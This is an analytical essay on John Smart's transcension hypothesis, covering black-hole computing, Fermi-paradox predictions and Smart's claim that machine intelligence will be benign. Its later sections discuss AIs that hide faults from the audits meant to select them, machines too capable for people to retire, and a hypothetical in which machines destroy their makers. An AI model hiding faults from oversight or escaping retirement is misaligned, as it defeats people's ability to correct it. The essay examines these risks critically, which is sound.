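Smart acknowledges that complex systems also spread outwards. Ocean life colonized the land, humans settled most of the planet, and he expects intelligent robots to colonize the solar system soon. He thinks these expansions are brief and limited, because a system stops spreading when it reaches its limits or when something more complex takes over.

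Chips are growing denser, but computing is now also expanding outward. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) reports that SpaceX has unveiled a data-centre satellite with a computing payload of about 120 kilowatts and plans a constellation of up to a million of them. If even a fraction reach orbit, advanced computing will occupy a larger region than it does today. Smart can call this another brief expansion, but his theory doesn't specify how long "brief" is, and on the lowest estimate above, a million years would be enough to fill the Galaxy.

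### What a black hole would offer

In the 2012 paper, Smart describes black holes as a "standard attractor" for higher intelligence. He argues that they may be ideal for computing, learning, harvesting energy, travelling forward in time, merging with other civilizations and reproducing universes.

This kind of time travel is ordinary physics, because clocks run slowly near a black hole. A clock held above the edge at a height of 1 per cent of the hole's radius would run at about a tenth of the speed of a distant clock. A civilization living there would see the rest of the universe age quickly. It could wait for its black hole to merge with those of other civilizations, and they could then pool what each had learned separately.

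It is far less clear that a civilization could survive the merger, or survive inside a black hole at all. According to general relativity, anything that falls into a black hole with the mass of the Sun reaches the centre within about 15 microseconds by its own clock. Smart's phrase "black-hole-like" could also describe a very dense object that has not collapsed into a black hole.

The claim about computing can be checked against the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation, published in 2000, of how powerful a one-kilogram computer could be if only the laws of physics limited it. Quantum mechanics sets a maximum of 2E/πħ operations per second, where E is the computer's energy and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. If all the mass counts as usable energy, E = mc², or about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules.

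| One-kilogram computer | One litre in volume | Compressed to a black hole |
|---|---|---|
| Width | About 10 centimetres | About 3 × 10⁻²⁷ metres |
| Operations per second | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ |
| Memory in bits | About 2 × 10³¹ | About 4 × 10¹⁶ |

Compressing the computer into a black hole improves communication between its parts but reduces its memory by a factor of more than 500 trillion. The maximum number of operations stays the same because it depends only on energy. In the one-litre computer, each bit can change billions of times while a signal crosses the machine, so the parts must work largely on their own. In the black hole, a signal crosses in about the time a bit takes to change. This makes the black hole ideal for a long calculation in which every step depends on the one before, but poor for anything that needs a lot of memory.

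A one-kilogram black hole would also evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. Larger black holes last much longer, but each of their bits changes more slowly. By Lloyd's formulas, a black hole with the mass of the Sun would change each bit only about 7,000 times a second, far more slowly than the transistors in a phone switch. It would have about 10⁷⁷ bits, but physicists don't know whether anyone could read the results from outside.

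Lloyd's figures support Smart in one respect. The maximum speed is about 40 orders of magnitude above that of a laptop in 2000, or more than 130 doublings. At one doubling every two years, computers would reach it in about 265 years, a very short time on a cosmic scale. Physical limits therefore leave plenty of room for computing to improve, but they don't imply that a black hole is the best place for it.

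### What astronomers should see

The 2012 paper makes two predictions that differ from those of most other answers to the paradox. Smart predicts that the weak radio, television and radar signals a young civilization leaks into space always stop once the civilization passes through its technological singularity, and that its planet later disappears from view as well. He also predicts that astronomers will find fewer planets with signs of life at the inner edge of the part of the Galaxy where life is possible, because planets there are older and more civilizations have had time to transcend. He calls this inner ring the "galactic transcension zone".

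To test the first prediction, astronomers would have to detect radio leakage from many civilizations and watch it end. They have yet to detect any, and Smart's theory implies that they would need great luck to do so. Human leakage would last about 150 years if it ended at his date of 2060. If a million civilizations arose at random times over the past two billion years and each leaked for 150 years, the chance that at least one is leaking at a given moment would be about 7 per cent. We should therefore expect radio silence whether Smart is right or we are alone.

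Testing the second prediction would require a survey of planetary atmospheres across thousands of light years, but NASA's planned Habitable Worlds Observatory is meant for planets around nearby stars. A shortage of living planets in the inner zone could also have another cause. Stars are more crowded there, so supernovae and other explosions could have sterilized more planets. Transcension would cause a detectable shortage only if a large share of living planets produced civilizations. If one in a million did, transcension would remove one living planet in a million, too few for any survey to detect.

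Ivliev describes the G-HAT survey, which used infrared data to look for galaxies where civilizations had turned much of the starlight into waste heat. It found no obvious cases. This counts against civilizations that use so much energy, which Smart doesn't expect to find either, but it is consistent with both transcension and an empty universe.

Smart concedes that it "may be impossible" with today's science to prove transcension, or to prove that it is the only path civilizations take. He still thinks the trend towards smaller spaces can be measured now, without a full physical theory.

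### Why nobody would send messages

A civilization could announce itself before it left. To explain why none has, Smart argues that neighbouring civilizations are so far apart, and transcend so quickly, that they rarely have time for a question and an answer. That leaves one-way messages and probes, which he thinks do harm.

Smart argues that every civilization has limited computing power and can explore only some of what there is to know. Civilizations that develop separately explore different things, so they have more to teach one another when they eventually merge. A message from an advanced civilization would lead its receivers to develop as the sender did, and they would know much the same things by the time they merged. He therefore suggests that all advanced civilizations may come to consider such messages wrong. This is a form of the "zoo hypothesis", in which aliens deliberately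 leave us alone.

In 2009 he applied the same reasoning to messages between universes. In Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*, a message is hidden in the digits of pi. Smart argued that a real message of this kind would steer every civilization that found it towards the same search for meaning.

The argument assumes that knowledge from outside makes a civilization less original. It could do the opposite, by giving the receivers ideas they would never have reached alone and could develop in their own way. The paper says that messages "may provably" reduce diversity, but no proof exists. The explanation also fails if a few civilizations disagree and send messages anyway. Ćirković similarly objects that the zoo hypothesis in general presumes a uniform policy across the Galaxy.

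### One exception is enough

In a mailing-list discussion of the 2002 paper, Leitl (2002) objected that if even one culture failed to transcend, it would multiply until others could detect it over very large distances. Transcension would therefore have to be very easy, or would have to destroy the probes civilizations had already sent out.

In *The transcension hypothesis*, Smart replies that civilizations that stay in ordinary space are "developmental failures". He expects them to be very rare, because organisms seldom fail late in their development.

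Even a low failure rate is a problem for Smart's explanation if there are enough civilizations. If one in a thousand fails and the Galaxy has produced 10,000, the chance that none has failed is about one in 22,000. An embryo that develops badly usually dies without offspring, but a civilization that fails by expanding could have descendants around millions of stars, a difference that the comparison with organisms leaves out. Smart accepted in his 2011 statement of the paradox that any single expansionist civilization would have had plenty of time to reach us. His explanation therefore requires transcension to have almost no exceptions, which would make it more reliable than anything in biology.

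Ćirković prefers explanations of the silence that need few independent causes. Nuclear war, for example, would explain it only if every civilization separately destroyed itself, but one burst of gamma rays could sterilize much of the Galaxy. He can't tell how well transcendence meets this standard, because the nature of the singularity remains a mystery. Smart would answer that development is a single cause acting everywhere, but whether the universe develops at all is itself disputed.

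Ćirković classes transcendence, including Smart's version, among the "neocatastrophic" solutions, in which something has kept aliens from reaching us or showing themselves. He does so because transcendence might look like a catastrophe from outside and because most such scenarios involve a sudden break. The label fits Smart's version awkwardly, since he expects the change to follow from a long and fairly regular trend.

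Ivliev, an independent researcher, objects instead that a civilization could turn inwards and still send out probes. A civilization that lives in one place can lose everything in one disaster, so it has a reason to keep copies of its knowledge around other stars. Sending them would take little energy. A ten-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, roughly what sunlight delivers to a square kilometre of space near Earth in nine hours. It could cross the Galaxy in about ten million years.

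Ivliev sums this up in the condition pV > c, where p is the chance per billion years of a disaster that destroys an unprotected civilization, V is the value it places on survival, and c is the cost of the probes. The formula overstates the benefit of the probes because it assumes that they remove the whole risk and create none, when self-copying machines could malfunction or become rivals. Still, c is so small that the condition would probably hold for some civilizations even after a large correction, and Ivliev's argument requires only some. He concludes that no civilization capable of building such probes has arisen within reach of us.

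Smart's ethical rule covers probes as well as messages, but his reason for it doesn't apply to a silent archive in an empty planetary system, which would influence nobody. A civilization living beside a black hole might even have more reason to keep backups. If its clocks ran at a tenth of the normal speed, it would have only a tenth as much time, by its own reckoning, to respond to a danger approaching from outside.

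## Why Smart expects machine intelligence to be benign

Smart's explanation of the silence requires almost every advanced civilization to follow the same ethical rule, and he expects those civilizations to be machines. His theory therefore depends on machines being reliably ethical. Since at least 2003 he has predicted that they will be, though his reasons have changed.

### How the view developed

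In the 2003 Stanford lecture, as Chou recorded it, Smart described the machines of about 2060 as "highly ethically constrained". They would help people copy their personalities into machines, which he thought would be reversible, "at least at first". In the decade before that, computers would quickly correct their own mistakes, but people would find it harder to see how they worked. He expected safety and oversight to be a central concern by then. Among his closing questions, he asked what options people would have for controlling computers that increasingly acted on their own.

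Smart argued the case at length in his 2021 essay *The Goodness of the Universe*, which followed the death of Alexander Zaitsev, a Russian astronomer who had been sending radio greetings to nearby stars since 1999. Zaitsev believed that any civilization able to receive them would be morally better than ours. Smart agrees that advanced intelligence would be morally better, and expects postbiological life to be "more ethical, empathic, and more self-constrained" than biological life could ever be. Even so, he preferred the more cautious position of the writer David Brin, who wanted an international debate before anyone sent more messages.

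By 2022 he was also asking how engineers could make AI safe. Danaylov (2022) interviewed him and the neuroscientist Danko Nikolic in *Danko Nikolic and John Smart on AI, Practopoiesis, and Autopoiesis*. Nikolic thinks AI needs to learn more from the brain. Smart wants it to imitate the rest of biology too, including the way genes build a body. He and Nakul Gupta were writing a newsletter, *Natural Alignment*, based on the thesis that AI will need both kinds of imitation to become smart, wise and safe. ("Alignment" means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to.) In the newsletter's tagline, which appears in the AI researcher Dileep George's recommendations, they promise "safer, more ethical, and loyal AI systems".

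Smart put this more strongly in a January 2025 essay for Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. He wrote that the only way to build trustworthy AI is to repeat what evolution built into us: intelligence, emotion, immunity, and an ethics that is both cooperative and competitive. He expected this to be slow, with AI improving only incrementally for ten years. Meanwhile, most people would hand over skills and decisions to it, and things would get worse before they got better. He thought truly self-improving AI would first require new discoveries in neuroscience and genetics.

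About a year later, he announced that self-improving AI had arrived. It had come without the discoveries he thought it needed, which leaves a gap in his argument. If copying biology is the only way to make AI trustworthy, AI that became self-improving another way isn't trustworthy yet. Smart doesn't discuss this in the 2026 essay, where he relies less on the design of any single machine and more on the many machines around it, which he expects to keep one another in check.

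In a podcast interview released on 30 January 2026, Smart compared the arrival of artificial general intelligence to the emergence of cells or brains, with similarly large jumps in speed and agency, according to *Evolution from Cells to Super-intelligence* (Faggella, 2026). The interview belongs to a series called "Worthy Successor", about which posthuman intelligences would deserve to steer the future. Smart's theory implies that development tends to produce worthy successors.

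### The argument from networks

Individuals die and species become extinct, but life as a connected whole has continued for 3.8 billion years and grown more complex. Smart concludes that selection favours the success of networks over that of their members. Networks that last also develop ways to regulate themselves. An animal has an immune system, and a society has ethics and empathy, which stop its members from wrecking the whole. Smart thinks this regulation gets stronger as a network becomes more complex. He expects machine intelligence to be the next network in a series that runs from genes through cells, brains and culture, so it should develop the strongest ethics so far.

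In the comments on the 2021 essay, a reader named Alex Tolley debated Smart and asked him what he meant by a network and what evidence showed that networks mattered in evolution. Smart said this might be hard to answer well today. He pointed to the genes that bacteria pass to one another and to estimates that a tenth of our genome came from viruses. These examples show that organisms share genes, but not that selection favours whole networks. Such selection would require many networks that compete and leave descendants, and Earth has only one biosphere. Smart could look for the competitors among universes, but then his argument would depend on his conjecture that universes reproduce.

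Smart argued that regulation increases over time, observing that adults are more predictable than children and that embryos fail far more often than adults. Tolley thought culture explained much of the difference between adults and children. Smart replied that old people everywhere settle into routines, even those with few social ties. Tolley attributed the higher failure rate of embryos to survivorship bias, since embryos with serious defects die early and the survivors were healthier from the start.

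An example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose half the embryos in a group each have a 50 per cent chance of dying every month, and the other half each have a 2 per cent chance. The group loses 26 per cent of its members in the first month but less than 4 per cent in the sixth, although no embryo has become safer. Smart accepted that early deaths play a part and said it wasn't clear to him which effect was larger, but his intuition was that organisms mostly do become more stable as they mature.

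Tolley's next objection was more damaging. He pointed out that an aging brain loses connections, so it becomes more predictable but less complex. Smart agreed, and said he had meant the stability of regulation, which rises as connections disappear. But his main claim is that ethics grows with complexity, and his analogy no longer supports that claim if regulation can become more stable while complexity falls.

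Another reader noted that regulation isn't the same as goodness either. The essay itself contains an example, the world of Ada Palmer's novel *Too Like the Lightning*, which Smart describes as technologically rich but subject to central control over what people say and believe. He considers such a future plausible, though not probable. A third reader pointed out that a civilization could treat its own members well and outsiders as we treat pigs. Even if machines develop a strong ethics among themselves, Smart still has to show that it would extend to humans.

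### The record of human violence

Smart cites three books as evidence that human societies have become kinder. Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* argues that violence has declined over history. Norbert Elias's *The Civilizing Process* (1939) covers what Smart calls a "chaotic improvement" in European ethics and empathy between 800 and 1900. Smart reads Rutger Bregman's *Humankind* as supporting Pinker with one correction, that life before the age of empires was much less violent than Pinker had thought.

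Smart treats this correction as a detail that gives the curve "more humps", but it is a serious problem for his argument. If early societies were fairly peaceful, violence must have risen as societies grew larger and more complex, and fallen only later. Goodness would then have declined as complexity increased during that period.

Tolley asked whether violence in rich countries had merely become subtler, for instance through imposed inequality. Smart replied that Bregman had dealt with Pinker's "ideologically motivated critics", which doesn't answer the question. They also disagreed about the fall of Rome. Tolley said Western civilization needed more than a thousand years to recover from it. Smart thought it had hurt Rome's institutions much more than the wider network, since useful techniques kept spreading through monks and water wheels, and scientific work moved to the Middle East. Tolley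 answered that travel and trade had become harder and life in England had got worse for many people, which looked to him like a network breaking up.

Even if Pinker is right, a decline in violence may be poor evidence that powerful machines will be benign. Smart accepts that technology lets people do evil on an ever larger scale. Violence can become rarer while the worst possible act becomes more destructive. The worst case matters more than the average when a technology could escape control.

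Smart acknowledges that the support is weak. He writes of his expectations for postbiological life that "there is little science today to prove or disprove such beliefs," though he thinks they are worth arguing for. The Acceleration Studies Foundation's list of his articles includes an earlier short summary of his theory, from 2004, titled "What I Believe But Cannot Prove".

### Whether intelligence brings good values

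Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with almost any final goal. A machine could be brilliant at making paperclips and have no other goal. Tolley raised a version of this worry when he asked whether robots would simply extend the "paperclip maximizers" we already have in corporations. Smart welcomed Tolley's agreement that postbiological life was coming but did not respond to this doubt.

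The thesis means that Smart can't infer good values from intelligence alone. It doesn't contradict him directly, because he thinks good values come from selection within networks as well as from intelligence. But he has to show that the pressures on machines resemble those that made humans cooperate. The thesis also doesn't show that dangerous machines are likely, because it concerns only what is possible.

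Yudkowsky, who spoke at the same 2006 Summit as Smart, has long disagreed. He argues that human kindness came from a particular evolutionary history that machines don't share, so programmers have to build in good values deliberately and may fail even with the best intentions. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* discusses a related fear that current training methods, because they reward behaviour, could produce a tangle of strange drives that happen to earn high rewards in training but lead to quite different behaviour in new situations.

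Smart thinks some values are universal, including reciprocity and the search for arrangements that benefit everyone. But reciprocity works best between parties that can help or hurt each other. Smart says machines learn at least seven million times faster than brains, and he doesn't see how biology can stay influential for much longer. These claims imply that machines will soon have little to gain from cooperating with unaided humans.

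Tolley gave Smart some support by citing the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who thought intelligence would converge everywhere because mathematics, logic and physics are the same everywhere. Smart liked the idea and extended it to values. Arithmetic converges because wrong sums cause trouble for anyone who relies on them, but it is much less clear that cruelty towards a weaker species causes trouble for the stronger one. Tolley himself doubted that the argument covered social life, which takes up more of our thinking than mathematics does.

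Other writers have started from biology and become less confident than Smart. Baldi and Segerie, in *The Parallels Between Natural and Artificial Intelligence Safety*, conclude from human history that natural intelligence is not safe, and that nature and people have had to add layers of defences. Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, also thinks we should base our expectations of safe AI on animals and humans. The essay *Biomimetic alignment* (2023) looks for lessons in how natural selection aligned animals' brains with their genes over 540 million years. That alignment is far from perfect. Contraception, for example, lets people enjoy sex without reproducing, the "goal" for which evolution made it enjoyable.

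The University of Cambridge's *Living with artificial intelligence* expresses the same hope as Smart for machines that are ethically better than we are. It presents this as something people have to bring about, because machines that only matched our moral record would be dangerous.

### One civilization and the average

Smart's claim is about averages. He distinguishes universal convergence, which every system of a certain complexity reaches, from majority convergence, which most reach. He thinks most convergence is majority convergence, and that healthy networks can cope with the exceptions. Democracies, for instance, can police their criminals as long as most citizens obey the law. But a network can cope only if the exceptions are weaker than the rest of it. Nobody can police a civilization that goes wrong on its own planet, or a machine stronger than everyone around it.

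One reader suggested that aggressive civilizations destroy themselves before they reach the stars, so the ones that remain are benign. Smart liked this idea very much, and described goodness as what is left after evolution has eliminated the bad. But even if the universe is as good as Smart believes, we could still have little protection. Suppose 100 civilizations build machines more capable than themselves, and the machines destroy their makers in 60 of them and turn out kind in the other 40. Every surviving civilization is benign, but one that is about to build such machines has only a 40 per cent chance of surviving.

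His comparison with embryos points the same way. He says survival is most doubtful early in development, and machine intelligence is only just beginning.

Smart calls catastrophes "catalytic" and takes comfort in what follows them. Earth's mass extinctions wiped out most species, he argues, but removed surprisingly little genetic diversity, and new forms then appeared faster than before. He thinks well-built networks generally get stronger under stress. But a network can get stronger even as many of its members die out, so humanity could be lost in a transition that would count as a success under Smart's theory.

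His answer is that many of us will gradually merge with the machines, starting with personal AIs that learn their owners' values and become something like digital twins. Tolley expected people on Earth to stay mostly biological, with some becoming cyborgs, while robots took over space. Another reader objected that we can't tell whether a mind would survive the move to a machine until we understand consciousness. Timing is also a problem, because merging can protect people only if it happens before machines become powerful enough to harm them. Machines have become autonomous about 15 years earlier than Smart forecast, so merging would have to come earlier too.

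### Domesticating the machines

In the 2021 comments, Smart favoured a hypothesis from Richard Wrangham's *The Goodness Paradox* that human groups domesticated themselves by killing or expelling their most violent members until the rest became more cooperative. Smart suggested that this had happened over the past 15,000 years and had shrunk our brains by about 10 per cent. A reader called Mike replied that such recent selection should have left some populations more violent than others, and that geneticists had found no good evidence of this. He also pointed out that societies often kill their reformers. Smart conceded that his date was much too specific and that the effect might be smaller than he had claimed.

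In 2026 he applied the same idea to AI. Smart writes that we are "domesticating our machines" by retiring the ones that don't work well with us and can't be fixed. He argues that unreliable or rogue AIs are useless to the emerging network, so the pressure to improve AI also makes it more accountable. AIs increasingly audit other AIs for bias and hidden deception, and he sees the beginnings of an AI immune system.

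This kind of selection can remove only faults that people notice. If people retire the AIs they catch misbehaving, the ones that remain may be well behaved or merely good at hiding their faults. Audits by other AIs help only if the auditors don't share the same faults.

The comparison with animals also has a limit. Farmers could keep breeding the tamest cattle because cattle were never going to outthink them, but Smart expects machines to become far more capable than people, who might then be unable to retire the unsuitable ones.

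Smart promises in his newsletter that AI will be both ethical and loyal, but a truly ethical machine would sometimes refuse to obey its owner. Owners could then select for loyalty over ethics, because the person deciding whether to keep a machine may be the one it disobeyed.

The behaviour of today's models can't show what a civilization of machines would be like after a thousand years. But Smart also says that domestication is already under way, and engineers could test how well it works by planting faults in some models and counting how many the auditing AIs find. Smart's essay gives no such figures.

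### What Smart advises

Smart wants to rely on a balance between large "top-down" AIs, run by companies and governments, and personal AIs that answer to individuals, rather than on any fixed set of laws or AI designs. Millions of personal AIs would resist a large system that overreached, and the large systems would help stop a personal AI that turned malicious. He cites a projection by Epoch AI that locally controlled AI will overtake the centralized kind by 2031. However, he expects many personal AIs to run in private clouds supplied by the major AI companies, which would give those companies some control over the systems that are supposed to restrain them.

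His advice to individuals has six parts:

- Help friends and colleagues who are afraid of AI to adapt to it.
- Support companies that are open about their work, study how their models behave, and treat them well in case they can suffer.
- Choose a personal AI that you control and that protects your privacy, and raise it with care, like a child.
- Use AI regularly in small doses, and ask it for the strongest argument against your own beliefs.
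- Never let a single AI make a critical decision. Consult at least two competing ones as well as people you trust, and pause if the AIs disagree.
- Look for solutions to social problems that people have already proposed but never managed to carry out.

The fifth is the most useful safeguard, but it works only to the extent that the systems make different mistakes. If each of two AIs endorses a bad decision one time in ten, and their errors are independent, both will endorse it one time in a hundred. If both learned the same error from similar training data, the second AI will not catch it.

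Smart also hopes that personal AIs will strengthen democracy. He cites research by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Mark Lichbach for the claim that no government has withstood a nonviolent movement that mobilized 3.5 per cent of the population. He suggests that in future this many people could direct their AIs to organize a boycott or send a regulator valid legal arguments while they sleep. But people who join a protest give up time and often take risks, which shows a government how much they care. Protesting through an AI overnight requires almost nothing of its owner, so governments may find such protests much easier to ignore.
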